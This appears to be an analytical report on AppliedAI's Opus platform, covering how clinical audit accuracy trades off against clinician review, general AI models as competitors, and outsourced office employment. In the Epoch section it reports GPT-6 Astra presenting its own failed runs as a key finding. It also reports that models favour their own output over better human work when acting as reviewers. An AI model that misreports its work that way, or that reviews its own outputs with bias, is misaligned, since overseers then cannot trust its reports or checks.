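| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No rate is enough |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was an even worse guide. The model used only five confidence levels and could reach the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

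GLM-5.2 had the opposite problem. Its estimate of 76.2% was just over the target, but the lower end of the margin of error, 72.5%, was below it. Better clinicians couldn't fix this, because they would see only one case in nine.

With Claude Sonnet 5, 704 of every 1,000 cases go through automatically, and about 114 of those are wrong. Clinicians review the other 296 and, at the success rate the team used, make 30 mistakes. So roughly four-fifths of the remaining mistakes are in cases no person sees, and an insurer that monitors only its reviewers' performance would miss them.

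The study's main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed this 90% success rate instead of measuring it. Sonnet's answers were probably already right in about 135 of the 296 cases sent to review, so a clinician who approved everything would be right about 46% of the time and add nothing. To reach 90%, a clinician who wrongly changed 5% of the right answers would have to fix about 86% of the wrong ones. That is far above the 45% break-even in AppliedAI's email example, and also above the 70% AppliedAI assumed there. If the clinician fixed 70% of the wrong answers, the whole system would get about 83% right instead of 85.6%, which is still a decent improvement on 72.5%.

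Real reviewers could do much worse than that if they come to trust the AI, and better models may make it harder for them to stay alert. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 tasks in which weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that appear only when several sources are compared. A reviewer with a minute per claim will notice an empty field but will probably miss a date in the doctor's note that contradicts a bill.

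Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Trooskens and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% more productive, although their work took 19% longer. An Opus customer could measure its reviewers by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they reject, as long as someone removes the planted cases before any payments are made.

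Opus also lets customers give the review to another AI agent. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test by the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that reviews work by the same model could easily have the same preference.

Some companies seem to be growing more cautious about removing human review. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% let agents make some changes to live software after automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. A 19-point drop in a month is suspiciously fast and may partly reflect who answered. The survey also covers only software changes, which are easier to undo than a refused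 scan.

In the clinical audit, even with good reviewers, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician once the accuracy target reached 85%. The systems tested don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and a more accurate model would need less review. But if clinicians are right 90% of the time and the model is right less often, no routing scheme of this kind could exceed 90% accuracy.

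### General models as competitors

A bigger danger for AppliedAI's investors is that general models become good enough for customers to do without its platform. OpenAI already sells its general model for some of the same work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms and update customer records. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models use ordinary computer software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

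Epoch's tests are a useful check on such claims because Epoch gives models tasks that its own staff do and grades the results as it would a colleague's. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong reported averages of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

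An AI agent can average 82% across its tasks without finishing any of them, because someone still has to find and repair the other 18%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one error that needed such repair. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token allowance, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a manager who read only the summary might have believed.

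However, the same report has a warning for AppliedAI. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models did best on clearly defined work and worst on tasks that required judgment. Copying the details of a claim into a system is among the most clearly defined office tasks, so it is likely to become easy for general models well before research does.

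Other tests give much lower scores, mostly because they give no credit for partial success or use harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 led The Decoder's 91-task benchmark but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. It cost over $31 a task, enough to pay for two to five hours of work at the offshore outsourcing prices that Opus quotes. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the same model produced work as good as a professional's in 15.8% of cases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first came out. Many of those projects are in fields such as architecture and animation, so the rate of improvement is more relevant to AppliedAI than the score itself.

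The clinical audit is a closer match for medical coding than any of these, because both jobs consist of reading a patient's record and applying a written standard. The best systems got about three-quarters of the audits right without help, which is too few for a hospital to bill on that basis. The hospital would need reviewers, a way to choose the cases they see, and a record of their decisions. A platform can provide all three.

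A platform also lets a company store its procedures outside the model. Shanghooshabad points out that procedures stored this way survive an upgrade or a change of supplier, and stay confidential. This is an advantage for AppliedAI, since Opus uses other companies' models and should improve as they do. It is less certain that AppliedAI can keep charging for what Opus adds to those models.

Customers may decide to build that part themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. McKinsey has a financial interest in AppliedAI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. Shanghooshabad has built a system that stores and checks workflows and another that runs them, which suggests that a large bank has people who could build their own version of Opus. However, NANDA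 found that projects with outside partners reached deployment twice as often as internal ones, but it collected its data in early 2025, when coding tools were much weaker.

Workflow design looks like the part of AppliedAI's business more exposed to competition from general models, which keep getting better at it. Permissions, connections to old claims systems and complete logs depend much less on the model's ability, but they are also less distinctive, and bigger software companies know how to build them.

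### Jobs in outsourced office work

If AI were already replacing outsourced office work on a large scale, employment figures should show it. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put the world's call centre workforce 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

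The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though there could be others, such as customers preferring to use an app.

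By contrast, the industry association in the Philippines, one of the biggest suppliers of this work, says that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI is "fueling its expansion".

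Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes information technology and back-office work as well as calls, and the country may be gaining jobs that richer countries are losing. Higher productivity also doesn't have to reduce employment. If AI let each worker handle 25% more cases and clients sent 29% more work because it had become cheaper, the industry would still need about 3% more people. However, an industry association has an incentive to emphasise growth.

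Neither figure is strong evidence about Opus, because it mostly processes documents rather than answering customers as call centres do, and a fall in one kind of work needn't mean a fall in the other. Continued growth in outsourcing could even benefit the investors, because firms such as Firstsource can sell Opus to their existing clients.

In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Some of those office jobs involve the data entry and document checking that AppliedAI wants to automate next.
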